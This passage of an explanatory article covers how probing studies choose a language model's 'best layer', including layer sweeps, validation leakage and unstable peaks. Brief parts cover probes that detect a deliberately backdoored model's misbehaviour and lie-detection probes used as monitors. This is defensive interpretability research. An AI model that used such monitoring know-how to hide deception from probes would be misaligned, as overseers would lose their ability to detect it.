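# The "best layer" in probing studies of language models: how it is chosen and what it leaves out

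## What is a probe, and what is its "best layer"?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a neural network (the numbers it computes on the way from input to output) to see whether they predict some property of the input. The network's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained. A language model has dozens of layers, each with its own activations, so researchers usually train one probe per layer, and many papers report only the result from the layer whose probe did best. Researchers often use this "best layer" as the place to monitor the model or intervene in it, which makes it easy to assume that the concept is located at that layer.

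### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, also known as blocks. In Qwen2.5, a widely studied family of open models, the smallest model has 24 layers and vectors of 896 numbers, and the largest has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, so the vector at the end of a sentence can depend on the words before it. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately.

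Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it to what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write this as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output of layer ℓ + MLP output of layer ℓ

The vector after layer ℓ, h(ℓ), is the embedding plus everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. An update from layer 5 is still a term in the sum at layer 20, although later layers may have cancelled it or added so much else that it is hard to pick out. A probe at layer 20 therefore measures the accumulated total, to which layer 20 contributed only the last update.

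### Texts that differ in one thing

Researchers train a probe for a concept on contrastive data, which pairs texts that express the concept with texts that do not. The paired texts should differ as little as possible in other ways. For *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) took facts from a public database and used a fixed template to write two sentences about each, one with the right answer and one with an answer that is right for someone else. For example, they paired the true sentence "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" with a false one that has "United States Marine Corps" instead. Length, grammar and topic therefore do little to distinguish the true sentences from the false ones.

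Removing every clue to the right answer is hard. One test pair concerns Genichi Kawakami's given name, with the options Gen'ichi and Angelo, so a reader can choose correctly without knowing who he is. On the given-name statements, a classifier given only single statements scored 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Two ways to read a concept from a vector

The commonest probe is logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds the products up and turns the total into a probability:

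p = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b to fit the labelled examples as closely as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. For Qwen2.5-7B, w has 3,584 weights, one per number in the vector. The points where p is exactly one half form a hyperplane, a flat surface that separates the texts the probe classifies as "true" from the rest. Researchers keep probes this simple because a more elaborate classifier might learn to compute the concept from other information in the vector.

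The second readout needs no iterative training. Average the activations of all texts in class A, do the same for class B, subtract, and divide by the length of the result:

u = (mean of A − mean of B) / ‖mean of A − mean of B‖

This unit vector u is the difference-of-means direction, and the score of a new text is u · h, the extent of its activation along that direction. Barez and colleagues describe how MacDiarmid and colleagues used the method in 2024, without the division by length. Each contrast pair was a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, followed by "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. The resulting direction identified the inputs on which a deliberately backdoored model would misbehave, scoring above 0.99 on the same scale from guessing to perfect, although the pairs contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour.

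The two methods can find different directions. A difference of means depends only on the class averages, while logistic regression also accounts for how the examples scatter around those averages and can give less weight to noisy directions. The two should roughly agree if both classes scatter in the same way and equally in all directions. Activations seldom scatter this way, so the best layer for one method may not be the best for the other.

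### What the scores measure

Accuracy is the share of held-out texts (those not used in training) that the probe labels correctly. It depends on the cut-off. If every true statement scores between 6 and 7 and every false one between 4 and 5, a probe with a cut-off at 3 labels everything true and gets half of a balanced test set right, even though the scores separate the classes perfectly. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly drawn text from class A scores higher than a randomly drawn text from class B, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 means the scores order the classes perfectly. Wu and Wei report 1 − AUROC as "probe error".

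Strictly speaking, two classes are linearly separable if some hyperplane has all of one class on one side and all of the other class on the opposite side. In practice, researchers treat separability as a matter of degree and measure it by a linear probe's score on held-out data. That score reflects only the information a linear classifier can extract, and the layer may contain more.

A probe can also score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this, using part-of-speech tagging (labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on). In their control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs, so a probe can succeed only by remembering each word's tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo,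 a 2018 language model that predates the spread of transformers. On its first layer, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer was only slightly more accurate on the real task, at 97.3%, but much better at memorising, with 92.8% on the control and a selectivity of 4.5.

Selectivity can also change which layer counts as best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer, which would inflate the accuracy of any probe trained on it.

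*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes the measure because a control task removes the ambiguity of real language. For example, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but it always has the same tag in the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially when the model had random weights, so it depends on the activations as well as on the probe. When comparing layers, that dependence looks more like a reason to run the control at every layer than an objection to using it.

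When a label applies to a whole text, there is no obvious word-by-word control, so a common substitute is to shuffle the labels and train the probe again. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) did this for probes on a 70-billion-parameter model, and from layer 16 onward the real labels beat all 200 shuffled runs. Shuffling rules out luck, but the probe could still be relying on clues in the prompts themselves. To check for this, the study trained the same kind of probe on a much smaller model that had never produced the behaviour in question. That probe still reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) of 0.72, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 on the large model's upper layers.

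### The layer sweep

A layer sweep repeats one probing experiment at every depth. The procedure is much the same from paper to paper:

1. Collect labelled texts and set some aside for testing. Wu and Wei divided theirs by relation, so the test statements concern kinds of fact that the probe never met in training.
2. Run the frozen model over every text and save the residual-stream vector after each layer, always at the same token position. Wu and Wei took the last token of the prompt, by which point attention has had the chance to gather up the whole statement.
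3. Fit a separate probe on the saved vectors of each layer, with the same training texts and the same procedure for choosing settings.
4. Score each probe on the held-out texts. Call the result for layer ℓ s(ℓ).
5. Plot s(ℓ) against ℓ. This is the separability curve.

The best layer is the one at which the curve is highest:

best layer = argmax over ℓ of s(ℓ)

*Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition, with a metric suited to the task, and calls the result the oracle layer. Even a nearly flat curve has a highest point, so the layer chosen this way may be only slightly better than the others.

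Wu and Wei ran such a sweep on all seven sizes of Qwen2.5, with 100,000 labelled true and false statements:

| Parameters | Layers | Best layer | Relative depth | Probe error saved compared with the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 24 | 16 | 67% | 0.084 |
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 18 | 64% | 0.085 |
| 3 billion | 36 | 27 | 75% | 0.056 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 19 | 68% | 0.049 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 31 | 65% | 0.022 |
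| 32 billion | 64 | 45 | 70% | 0.025 |
| 72 billion | 80 | 64 | 80% | 0.018 |

At the first layer, probes performed close to chance on every model, with an error between 0.40 and 0.48. At every model size, the error then fell to a minimum and rose again before the last layer. Using the last layer instead of the best one increased the error much less in the largest models than in the smallest.

Relative depth, in the fourth column, is the layer number divided by the number of layers, ℓ/L. It allows comparison between models with different numbers of layers, since layer 19 is about two thirds of the way through a 28-layer model but still in the first quarter of an 80-layer one. For example, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that in LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models, the AUROC for a given model and concept varied by at most 0.04 between layers at relative depths of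 3/8 and above.

Papers number layers differently. In *How Much is Left?* (2026), layer 0 is the embedding and layer L is the output of the last block. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies a robot-control model built on Gemma, labels the layers L0 to L17 and calls L17 the final one, so L0 is presumably the output of the first block. "Layer 10" is then the output of the tenth block in the first paper and of the eleventh in the second. A difference of one layer hardly matters in an 80-layer model, but in an 18-layer model it shifts the relative depth by more than five percentage points, which is as large as some of the differences between models in the table above.

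### Where the practice comes from

Layer-by-layer linear probes go back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compares them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. The networks in the paper classified images, and the probes predicted the same classes that the networks had learned to output. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, the probe error was 0.94 after the first block and 0.31 after the last. It fell almost steadily in between, rising only once, from 0.76 to 0.77.

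Linear separability rises steadily through the layers even though a layer cannot add information about the image that was not in the layer below, a result known as the data processing inequality. Alain and Bengio explain that the network changes the form of the information until a linear classifier can use it. They attribute the rise to training. The last step of an image classifier is itself a linear classifier, so training pushes the final features towards linear separability, and any separability in lower layers is a by-product. Some of the rise occurs without training. In a small network for handwritten digits with random weights, the probe error fell from 8% to 2% along the layers.

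Alain and Bengio did not need to choose a layer. The probe on the last layer did best, as one would expect, and they used the probes to monitor and diagnose networks. In one demonstration, they showed that half of a network they had deliberately made too deep was doing nothing useful. But they also pointed out that the labels need not be the ones the network was trained on, and researchers now probe language models with such other labels.

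A language model is trained to predict the next token, which pushes its final vector to make that token easy to read off. Whether a statement is true may have little bearing on the next token. For example, a full stop can follow "served in United States Army" whether or not Bruce Darnell served in it. So there is no general reason for true and false statements to be most separable at the last layer, and the curves in Wu and Wei's sweep start to fall before it. Batra and colleagues found much the same with older and smaller models, most of them under 600 million parameters. Across 383 combinations of encoder model and task, the last layer was best in only 23.5% of cases, and the best layer beat it by 3.0 percentage points on average.

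Once the last layer is no longer the obvious choice, researchers have to pick one. In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry (2026) describes picking the peak layer as the dominant way to extract a concept from a model. He objects that this shows where the concept is most legible but leaves out how it became so through the earlier layers. Henry is an independent researcher, his papers on the subject are preprints, and their second versions withdraw several claims made in the first. But Barez and colleagues, in their standards for probing studies, also ask researchers to analyse the trend across layers as well as the peak.

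## How do researchers choose the layer?

A layer sweep scores every layer, but studies differ in what they score and which texts they use. Some rank layers by a probe's performance, some by the distance between classes, and some by how much the model's output changes when researchers alter a layer's activations. Others use a middle or final layer by custom. When researchers choose the best layer and report its score on the same texts, that score tends to be too high because it is the highest of several noisy scores. When *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models for brain recordings, chose the layer on validation data instead of test data, the peak score fell by 0.034 on average.

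### The highest validation score

The usual safeguard is to choose the layer on a third set of texts, the validation texts, kept apart from the training and test texts. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which tests whether activations at one point in a story predict attributes of later events, follows this procedure:

1. Fit probes on the training stories at every layer, one for each attribute and each distance ahead.
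2. For each probe, try five strengths of the penalty on large weights and keep the one that scores best on the validation stories. The score is average precision, a ranking measure that suits rare classes.
3. Average the validation scores over attributes and distances, so that each layer has one number.
4. Keep the layer with the highest number, or the earlier layer if two tie exactly.
5. Score that layer's probes on the test stories.

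Cross-validation serves the same purpose without a separate validation set. It splits the training data into several parts, trains on all but one, scores the probe on the part left out, and repeats until each part has been left out once. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used it on the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept the earliest layer with the highest AUROC. They base their conclusions on different datasets. They trained their deception probes on 306 true facts, each presented once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be deceptive. The tests include 742 replies by characters who have an incentive to lie, and they used none of these replies to train the probe or choose the layer.

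Some sweeps skip layers to save work. *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026), which probes whether a model is about to fill in a software tool's parameters correctly, tested every fourth layer up to layer 32, plus the last layer. The best of these was about two thirds of the way through the network, but one of the skipped layers could be better.

Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, used a looser version of the procedure. They asked whether language models recognise that a mathematics problem has no solution, using 313 solvable problems and 1,102 variants that lack a necessary fact or contain a contradiction. They trained two logistic-regression probes on each of seven models. The "knowledge" probe predicts whether the problem is solvable, and the "verbalization" probe predicts whether the model's written response treats it as solvable.

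For simplicity, the researchers report each model's results at the layer with the highest probing accuracy and use that layer in all later analyses. Where the two probes had different best layers, the scores differed little, and they chose the layer that most consistently did best within the model family. They used layer 16 for the two Llama-based models, layer 18 for the smaller Qwen3 models, and layer 36 for the larger Qwen3 models and Gemma.

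The main results are AUROCs of 0.655 to 0.872 for knowledge and 0.831 to 0.937 for verbalization, measured on held-out validation data. The paper names no further split for choosing the layer, so it probably used the same data to choose the layer and to compute these scores. This reuse matters little for the finding that both properties are decodable, since every score is far above 0.5. It could matter more for the finding that verbalization is easier to decode than knowledge. The gap is 0.189 in one Llama model but only 0.026 in one of the larger Qwen3 models, and 0.026 is about the size of the inflation in the brain-recording study. An appendix gives the curves for all sampled layers. In most models they peak in the middle-to-late layers and then level off or decline slightly.

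In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how reasoning models correct themselves, probe performance varies so little across layers that the best layer hardly stands out. The researchers planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning that four models write before their final answer. The models often didn't correct the error in their reasoning but still gave the right final answer. The researchers trained linear probes to distinguish these final answers from the correct final answers to the same questions in runs without a planted error.

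They define the best layer as the one with the highest AUROC and the lowest expected calibration error (the average mismatch between a probe's confidence and its accuracy) on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. They therefore chose the layers using the same GSM8K scores they report, which range from 0.998 to 1.000. However, the same layers scored 0.996 to 1.000 on MATH500, a harder collection that they did not use to choose the layers.

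Choosing the best layer can have raised these scores very little, because AUROC was close to 1.0 over most of the depth of every model, and on GSM8K almost from the first layers. So AUROC can hardly have been the reason for choosing layer 21 of Qwen3-4B over its neighbours. The choice probably depended on calibration, which improved markedly in the middle layers. The high score is good evidence that the two kinds of run are separable, but the chosen layer is weak evidence of where they become so.

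### Distance between classes

A study can also rank layers without training a probe. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs*, wanted a model to find several different solutions to a problem instead of repeating one. They used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Answers with the same underlying logic count as one solution category, so 7 × 5 − 10 − 1 and 7 × 5 − (10 + 1) belong together. Fang and colleagues looked for the layer at which the categories lie furthest apart:

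1. Sample 512 responses from Qwen3-8B to each of 204 problems.
2. At every layer, average the activations over the tokens of the final answer, which gives one vector per response.
3. Average these vectors within each solution category to find its centre.
4. Measure the average distance between centres and the smallest distance between any two.
5. Compute the silhouette score, which measures how tightly the individual responses cluster by category.

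For a single response, the silhouette score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the other responses in its own category and b is its average distance to those in the nearest other category. A score near 1 means that the response sits well inside its own group, and a negative score means that it lies closer to another group.

Layer 32 of 36 did well on both the distances between class centres and the silhouette score, so Fang and colleagues used it in their main experiments. Distance alone would be an unreliable guide. Doubling the length of every vector at a layer would double the distances between centres without changing the silhouette score or making the classes easier to separate. Activations often grow longer with depth as layers add to the residual stream, so distance may favour late layers like this one.

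Fang and colleagues then used the same 204 problems for one of their main comparisons, which tested how well the similarity of two vectors reveals whether two responses belong to the same solution category. Averages over the answer tokens gave an AUROC of 0.92, and averages over the whole response gave 0.58. The comparison slightly favours the answer tokens, because the researchers chose the layer to suit them. But a separate text-embedding model, which required no choice of layer, gave similar results, with 0.95 for answers and 0.57 for whole responses.

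Their search method uses these vectors to avoid following similar lines of reasoning. On the Game of 24, it found 69% of the solution categories, compared with 62% for ordinary sampling. This result again comes from the problems they used to choose the layer, but the method also increased diversity on two tasks they had not used for that choice, one in chemistry and one in software testing.

### The effect of an intervention

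The procedures so far rank layers by how well an observer can separate the classes. Researchers who want to change the model's behaviour can rank them by the effect of an intervention instead. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, did this for questions about a passage that may or may not contain the answer:

1. Subtract the average activation for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones, at every layer and at each of several token positions just before the model's reply.
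2. Take a validation question, add one of these difference vectors to the activation at the same layer and position, and let the model continue from there.
3. Record the probability p that the reply begins with "un". The prompt tells the model to reply "unanswerable" when the passage lacks the answer, and "un" is the first token of that word in both models tested.
4. Average log(p / (1 − p)) over the validation questions. This is the vector's steering score.
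5. Keep the layer and position with the highest steering score.

Lavi and colleagues keep the difference vector at its original length, so adding it moves the average answerable activation exactly onto the average unanswerable one. The shift at each layer therefore equals the distance between the two class averages at that layer. Bajwa and Poesio rescale their directions to achieve the same thing. Without such a rule, a layer could score best merely because the intervention there was stronger.

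Lavi and colleagues used 1,200 examples from each of four datasets to compute the vectors, 800 to choose among them and 2,000 for the final test, so the main scores come from data not used to compute or choose the vectors. The chosen layers were consistently near the middle of the model. The researchers chose the layer by intervening on the model, but then used the direction as a detector by measuring how far a new activation extends along it. On the dataset it came from, the direction had an average F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 83.7% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, slightly below the 86.5% of a logistic-regression classifier. On other datasets, its recall of unanswerable questions fell by 7.4% on average, compared with 30.2% for the classifier. The two detectors also differ in how the direction is computed, so the smaller drop cannot be attributed to the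 choice of layer alone.

Phan and colleagues chose a second layer in each model by a similar method. They added the difference of means between error-recovery runs and undisturbed runs at one layer at a time, then subtracted it instead, and measured accuracy on GSM8K training questions both times. They kept the layer with the largest gap between the two accuracies:

| Model | Best layer for probing | Best layer for steering | Accuracy gap at the steering layer (percentage points) |
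|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21 | 21 | 38.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 31 | 13 | 20.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 28 | 28 | 11.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 38 | 44 | 16.5 |

The main steering results come from other benchmarks, including one of Olympiad-level mathematics, so they do not reuse the questions used to choose the layer. In two of the four models, steering worked best at a different layer from probing. Bajwa and Poesio also report that the best layer for steering can come well before the best layer for detection.

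Ranking layers by intervention takes more computation than ranking them by probing. A probing sweep needs only one pass through the model per text, because that pass yields the activations of all layers. An intervention sweep needs a new pass for each candidate layer, or at least the part of the pass above the altered layer. For a 32-layer model and a single token position, that means 32 interventions per validation text.

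### A fixed depth

Some researchers choose the layer in advance. According to Lavi and colleagues, Slobodkin and colleagues trained a classifier for unanswerable questions on the last layer in 2023. Because this choice uses no data, it cannot inflate the score. However, another layer may do better, as Wu and Wei found when they tested the last layer in seven models. In all seven, a different layer did better.

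*SkillEval* (2026) measures how much probe performance is lost by using one middle layer for several metrics. The study probes a model for six metrics of the quality of an AI agent's skills and finds that layer 16 works reasonably well for all of them, although the best layer differs from metric to metric. For five metrics, the validation AUROC at layer 16 was within 0.031 of the best sampled layer, and one of these scored 1.000 at every sampled layer. For the sixth, the AUROC was 0.889 at layer 16, compared with 0.992 at layers 4 and 8. But layer 4 was close to chance for another metric, whose AUROC rose from 0.508 there to 0.913 at layer 16.

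### Why one layer?

Henry criticises the best-layer convention but grants that it is computationally convenient and empirically grounded. One convenience is that saving a single layer takes less storage. At two bytes per number, the vector for one token at one layer of Qwen2.5-7B takes about 7 kilobytes, so saving the last token's vector for 100,000 statements takes about 0.7 gigabytes for one layer and 20 for all 28. If a study saves every token of long texts, one layer may fit on a disk when all 28 do not.

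Saving computation is a weaker reason to use a single layer. A linear probe on one layer of that model needs 3,584 multiplications per token, and probes on all 28 layers need about 100,000, while the model itself performs billions. Bajwa and Poesio cite a probe by McKenzie and colleagues that rivalled fine-tuned language models as a monitor while using up to a million times less computation. Even if reading every layer multiplied that probe's computation by 28, it would still need little. A single layer does keep a monitor simple, with one set of weights and one threshold to maintain.

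Researchers who intervene on a model by adding a vector have to choose where to add it, but they can choose more than one layer. Bajwa and Poesio, for example, steer a block of layers and compute a separate direction for each.

Using a single layer also makes results comparable. Xiros and colleagues can fit seven models and two probes in one small table, which they couldn't do with whole curves. They also measure the angle between the knowledge and verbalization directions, which requires both directions to come from the same layer. This is a good reason to use a shared layer even when each probe does slightly better at another one.

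### Engineering choice or claim about the model

"Layer 18 is the best layer" can be a claim about a tool, meaning that a probe or intervention at layer 18 works at least as well as the alternatives. Researchers can test this on fresh data from the intended use, and the claim still holds if layer 17 works equally well. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) treats its choice of layer this way. In three model families, the AUROC hardly changed with depth, and the paper notes that the chosen layer is representative of its neighbours. The choice did matter in Qwen2.5, where detectors that project activations onto a direction scored below 0.80 across layers 2 to 20. Layer 22, which was chosen on validation data, reached 0.975.

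Calling layer 18 the "best layer", for example, can also mean that the model represents or computes the concept there. That claim needs more support. The layer should stand out from its neighbours by more than chance, and it should keep doing so with other texts and other kinds of probe. A probe score is not enough to show that the model uses the concept at that layer. Xiros and colleagues could read the concept with probes in Qwen3, Llama and Gemma models, but steering at the chosen layer increased abstention in the Qwen3 models they report and had no detectable effect in Llama and Gemma.

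Within a single sentence, a paper can go from choosing a layer because it works to claiming that a function is located there. Phan and colleagues swept the layers and found one where steering works. They then suggest that this layer is the primary locus of the model's self-critique. But they also report that the gap between positive and negative steering is most noticeable across the middle layers, which fits a broad region at least as well as a single locus.

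Most objections to the best-layer convention concern the claim about the model. Henry also objects to that claim, but he still recommends using a single layer to extract a concept, usually one after the peak.

A layer chosen for a practical tool is a poor choice mainly when the data used to choose it differ from the data the tool will be used on. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on medical facts in textbook language and tested them on four registers. Picking the best layer for each register gave an average AUROC gap of 0.095 between registers. Using one fixed layer per model gave a similar gap when the layer was chosen using all four registers. The gap was larger when the layer was chosen using only textbook language, as it has to be when no other data are available.

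*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports a more extreme case with Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers. The study's usual validation procedure selected layers 4 and 5 for two published lie-detection probes, but at those layers the probes performed weakly or close to chance on most evaluations. This may have happened because the validation texts shared a cue with the training texts, such as a turn of phrase, that is already easy to detect in early layers. For its main results, the study instead used role-play data to choose the layers for these two probes, which gave layers 22 and 36.

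## How stable is the chosen layer?

A second layer sweep on the same model often picks a different best layer, even for the same concept. The texts, the token position or the kind of probe may have changed, or the test set may be too small to rank the layers reliably. This often matters little to someone who just needs a probe that works, because neighbouring layers tend to score almost the same, but it matters more for a claim about where the model represents a concept.

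### Where peaks fall

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared layers on 32 text-embedding tasks, in which the model turns a text into a useful vector. Intermediate layers consistently gave stronger features than the last layer, both in transformers and in state-space models, which don't use attention. This still leaves a wide range of candidates, because most of a network's layers are intermediate.

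Batra and colleagues give a finer picture. They located the peak of 617 separability curves, each for one combination of model, dataset, way of reading out a vector and type of probe, averaged over three training runs. They then divided each of their 25 models into thirds:

| Task | Curves | Peak in first third | Peak in middle third | Peak in last third | Best layer minus last layer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
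| Classifying single texts | 287 | 42% | 10% | 48% | 5.2 |
| Classifying pairs of texts | 158 | 13% | 30% | 56% | 2.2 |
| Rating sentence similarity | 82 | 13% | 40% | 46% | 11.1 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 90 | 33% | 34% | 32% | 1.2 |
| All | 617 | 30% | 23% | 48% | 4.6 |

A point is one percentage point of accuracy, except for sentence similarity, where it is 0.01 in rank correlation. No fixed depth suits all four tasks. Almost half of the peaks are in the last third of the layers, nearly a third are in the first third, and the middle third has the fewest.

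The even split between the thirds in the multiple-choice row may be due to chance, which would decide the best layer if the curves were nearly flat. The best layer's small advantage over the last one is consistent with this. The choice of layer clearly matters for sentence similarity, where the best layer is far ahead of the last.

The gaps in the last column are probably a little too large, because Batra and colleagues appear to choose the best layer using the same test scores that they use to measure its advantage. The models are also small, and only four are decoders, the type that generates text from left to right and underlies most chatbots.

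### Same model, same concept, different peak

Part of the spread in the table comes from how the researchers turned a text into one vector. Some curves use mean pooling, which averages the activations of all the text's tokens. Others use the activations of a single token, either the last one or the special token that BERT-style models put at the start of every text to gather a summary. On the single-text classification tasks, 61% of the mean-pooling curves peaked in the first third of the model. Only 23% of the single-token curves peaked that early, and 67% peaked in the last third. The two sets of curves cover almost the same models and datasets, so this choice accounts for most of the difference. The classification row in the table combines both sets, which is why so few of its curves peak in the middle.

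Batra and colleagues suggest a plausible mechanism. Many individual words carry evidence of a text's class, and averaging over tokens can collect this evidence in the early layers. A single token's representation includes evidence from other words only after attention has brought it to that position. In one group of models trained to embed sentences, the median peak was at a relative depth of 0.08 with mean pooling and 0.83 with the last token. In a 12-layer model, these depths correspond to layers 1 and 10. A researcher who used only one of these methods could easily conclude that the model encodes the class early or late, depending on the method.

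The words around the target matter as well. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, probed ten models for 58 properties of words, such as how concrete a word is, how pleasant, and at what age people learn it. Most of the values come from human ratings or from experiments on reading and listening. Five of the models are encoders, which read a text in both directions at once, and five are decoders with 14 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers obtained each word's vector in three ways:

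- They gave the model the word alone.
- They put the word into the question "What is the meaning of the word …?"
- They ran the model on 50 sentences from a web corpus that contain the word, and averaged the word's vectors.

They then fitted a linear regression, with a penalty on large weights, to random samples of 4,000 words at every layer. They scored the regression by R², the share of the variation in the ratings that it predicts for words not used to fit it.

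Probe performance peaked later and varied more from layer to layer when the word was presented alone. With context, the probes did better on all 58 properties and stayed at 80 to 90% of their peak performance through large parts of the network. Tikhomirova and Wulff report that changing the extraction method altered the performance curves about as much as changing the model. A sharp late peak for isolated words therefore partly reflects the lack of context, since the same property is accessible over a much wider range of layers in ordinary sentences.

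What stayed more stable was the order of the properties. How often a word occurs was easiest to read in relatively early layers, while emotional and sensory properties came later. To compare positions, the researchers used a centre of mass instead of the highest point:

centre of mass = Σ (ℓ/L) · Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

Here Δ(ℓ) is the amount by which a layer's score exceeds that of the worst layer. Every layer contributes to the centre of mass, so a small change in one score hardly affects it. With vectors averaged over sentences, the order of the properties correlated positively between every pair of models, and above 0.70 between some models of the same architecture. With isolated words, the agreement was noisier. The centre of mass can fail to distinguish a nearly flat curve from a sharp peak halfway up the network, because both can give a value near 0.5.

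### Another score, another layer

The same study shows that the best layer can depend heavily on the score. In the encoders, 30% of the best layers were in the last fifth of the network when chosen by plain R², but only 7% were when chosen by selectivity, which compares the real labels with random ones. The share in the decoders was below 1% with either score.

Tikhomirova and Wulff shuffle the ratings between words and test on words the probe has not seen, so memorising does not help the probe as it does in Hewitt and Liang's control task. Predictions learned from shuffled ratings are worse than always guessing the average, so the control R² is negative, ranging from −0.58 to −0.01. Subtracting it raises the selectivity score, most of all at the layers where the probe overfits random labels most. A peak in this kind of selectivity may therefore partly reflect overfitting, so the plain R²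 curve should be shown beside it.

Henry measures separation without training a probe, by dividing the distance between the class averages by the spread within the classes. He points out that two layers with the same value can still differ in how well a classifier could separate the classes. The spread includes variation in every direction, even directions that do not make the classes harder to separate. The layer with the highest value therefore need not be the layer where a probe is most accurate.

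### New texts and a different probe

To see what the texts and the type of probe do, one can look at three medium-sized models and a single concept. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, trained probes to distinguish true answers from false ones. The models are quantized, which means that they store each weight in only four bits so as to fit on a small graphics card. The study uses four collections of 400 items:

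- TruthfulQA pairs correct answers with wrong ones that mimic common human errors.
- HaluEval-QA supplies a passage of background knowledge with each question.
- FEVER contains claims that Wikipedia supports or refutes.
- A synthetic set has simple statements about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planets.

The table gives the best block first for a linear probe and then for a small neural network with two hidden layers. Block 0 is the embedding.

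| Texts | Llama-3.1-8B (32 blocks) | Mistral-7B (32 blocks) | Qwen2.5-7B (28 blocks) | AUROC of the best linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 13 / 14 | 16 / 16 | 19 / 19 | 0.904 to 0.915 |
| HaluEval-QA | 15 / 15 | 18 / 18 | 19 / 25 | 0.997 to 0.998 |
| FEVER | 17 / 17 | 14 / 15 | 20 / 21 | 0.921 to 0.960 |
| Synthetic | 32 / 28 | 18 / 20 | 17 / 18 | 0.998 to 1.000 |

Across the three natural-language collections, the linear probe's best layer varied by four layers in Llama and Mistral but by only one in Qwen. Wu and Wei also found that layer 19 was best in Qwen2.5-7B, using different true and false statements and without this quantization. The two independent studies agree to within about one layer, which is good evidence that the region is real.

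The smaller movements look more like noise. If FEVER's claims needed more processing than TruthfulQA's answers, one would expect FEVER to peak later in every model. Among the three natural-language collections, FEVER peaks latest in Llama but earliest in Mistral.

The test set had 80 items, 40 with true answers and 40 with false ones. At that size, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.91 on a single test set is about 0.03. Aiersilan estimates that using one fixed block per model (about block 15 for Llama, 16 for Mistral and 20 for Qwen) instead of the best block would lower AUROC by at most 0.02, which is less than that standard error.

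Two entries in the table stand out. For Qwen on HaluEval-QA, changing the probe moved the best block from 19 to 25, more than a fifth of the network, but the two probes' AUROCs were 0.997 and 0.998. The test set yields 1,600 pairs of a true and a false answer, so a difference of 0.001 is only one or two more pairs ranked in the wrong order. For Llama on the synthetic set, the best block for the linear probe was the last one. Both results come from curves that are flat at the top, so neither is good evidence that the model handles the truth of these answers at a different depth.

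### Plateaus

A plateau is a run of layers whose scores are too close to distinguish given the sampling error. On HaluEval-QA, the neural-network probe on Llama stayed at an AUROC of about 0.998 from roughly block 12 to block 24. On the synthetic set, the AUROC reached 1.000 at several late blocks, so Aiersilan calls the argmax "arbitrary".

One cause is a test that is too easy. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so it cannot rank layers that all order the classes perfectly, though they may still differ in other respects. At Llama's best block on the synthetic set, the linear probe had an AUROC of 1.00 but an accuracy of only 0.933, because its cut-off misclassified some items. Choosing by accuracy could therefore give a different block. A harder test set, with wrong answers that are more difficult to spot, would better show whether the layers differ.

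Plateaus also occur well below the ceiling. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, compared ways of training probes on six models and six sets of human-written texts, and reported both the accuracy at the chosen layer and the average over all layers. With their own method, a logistic regression whose penalty they tune separately at each layer, the chosen layer was ahead of the average layer by this much:

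| Model | Average over layers | Chosen layer | Difference |
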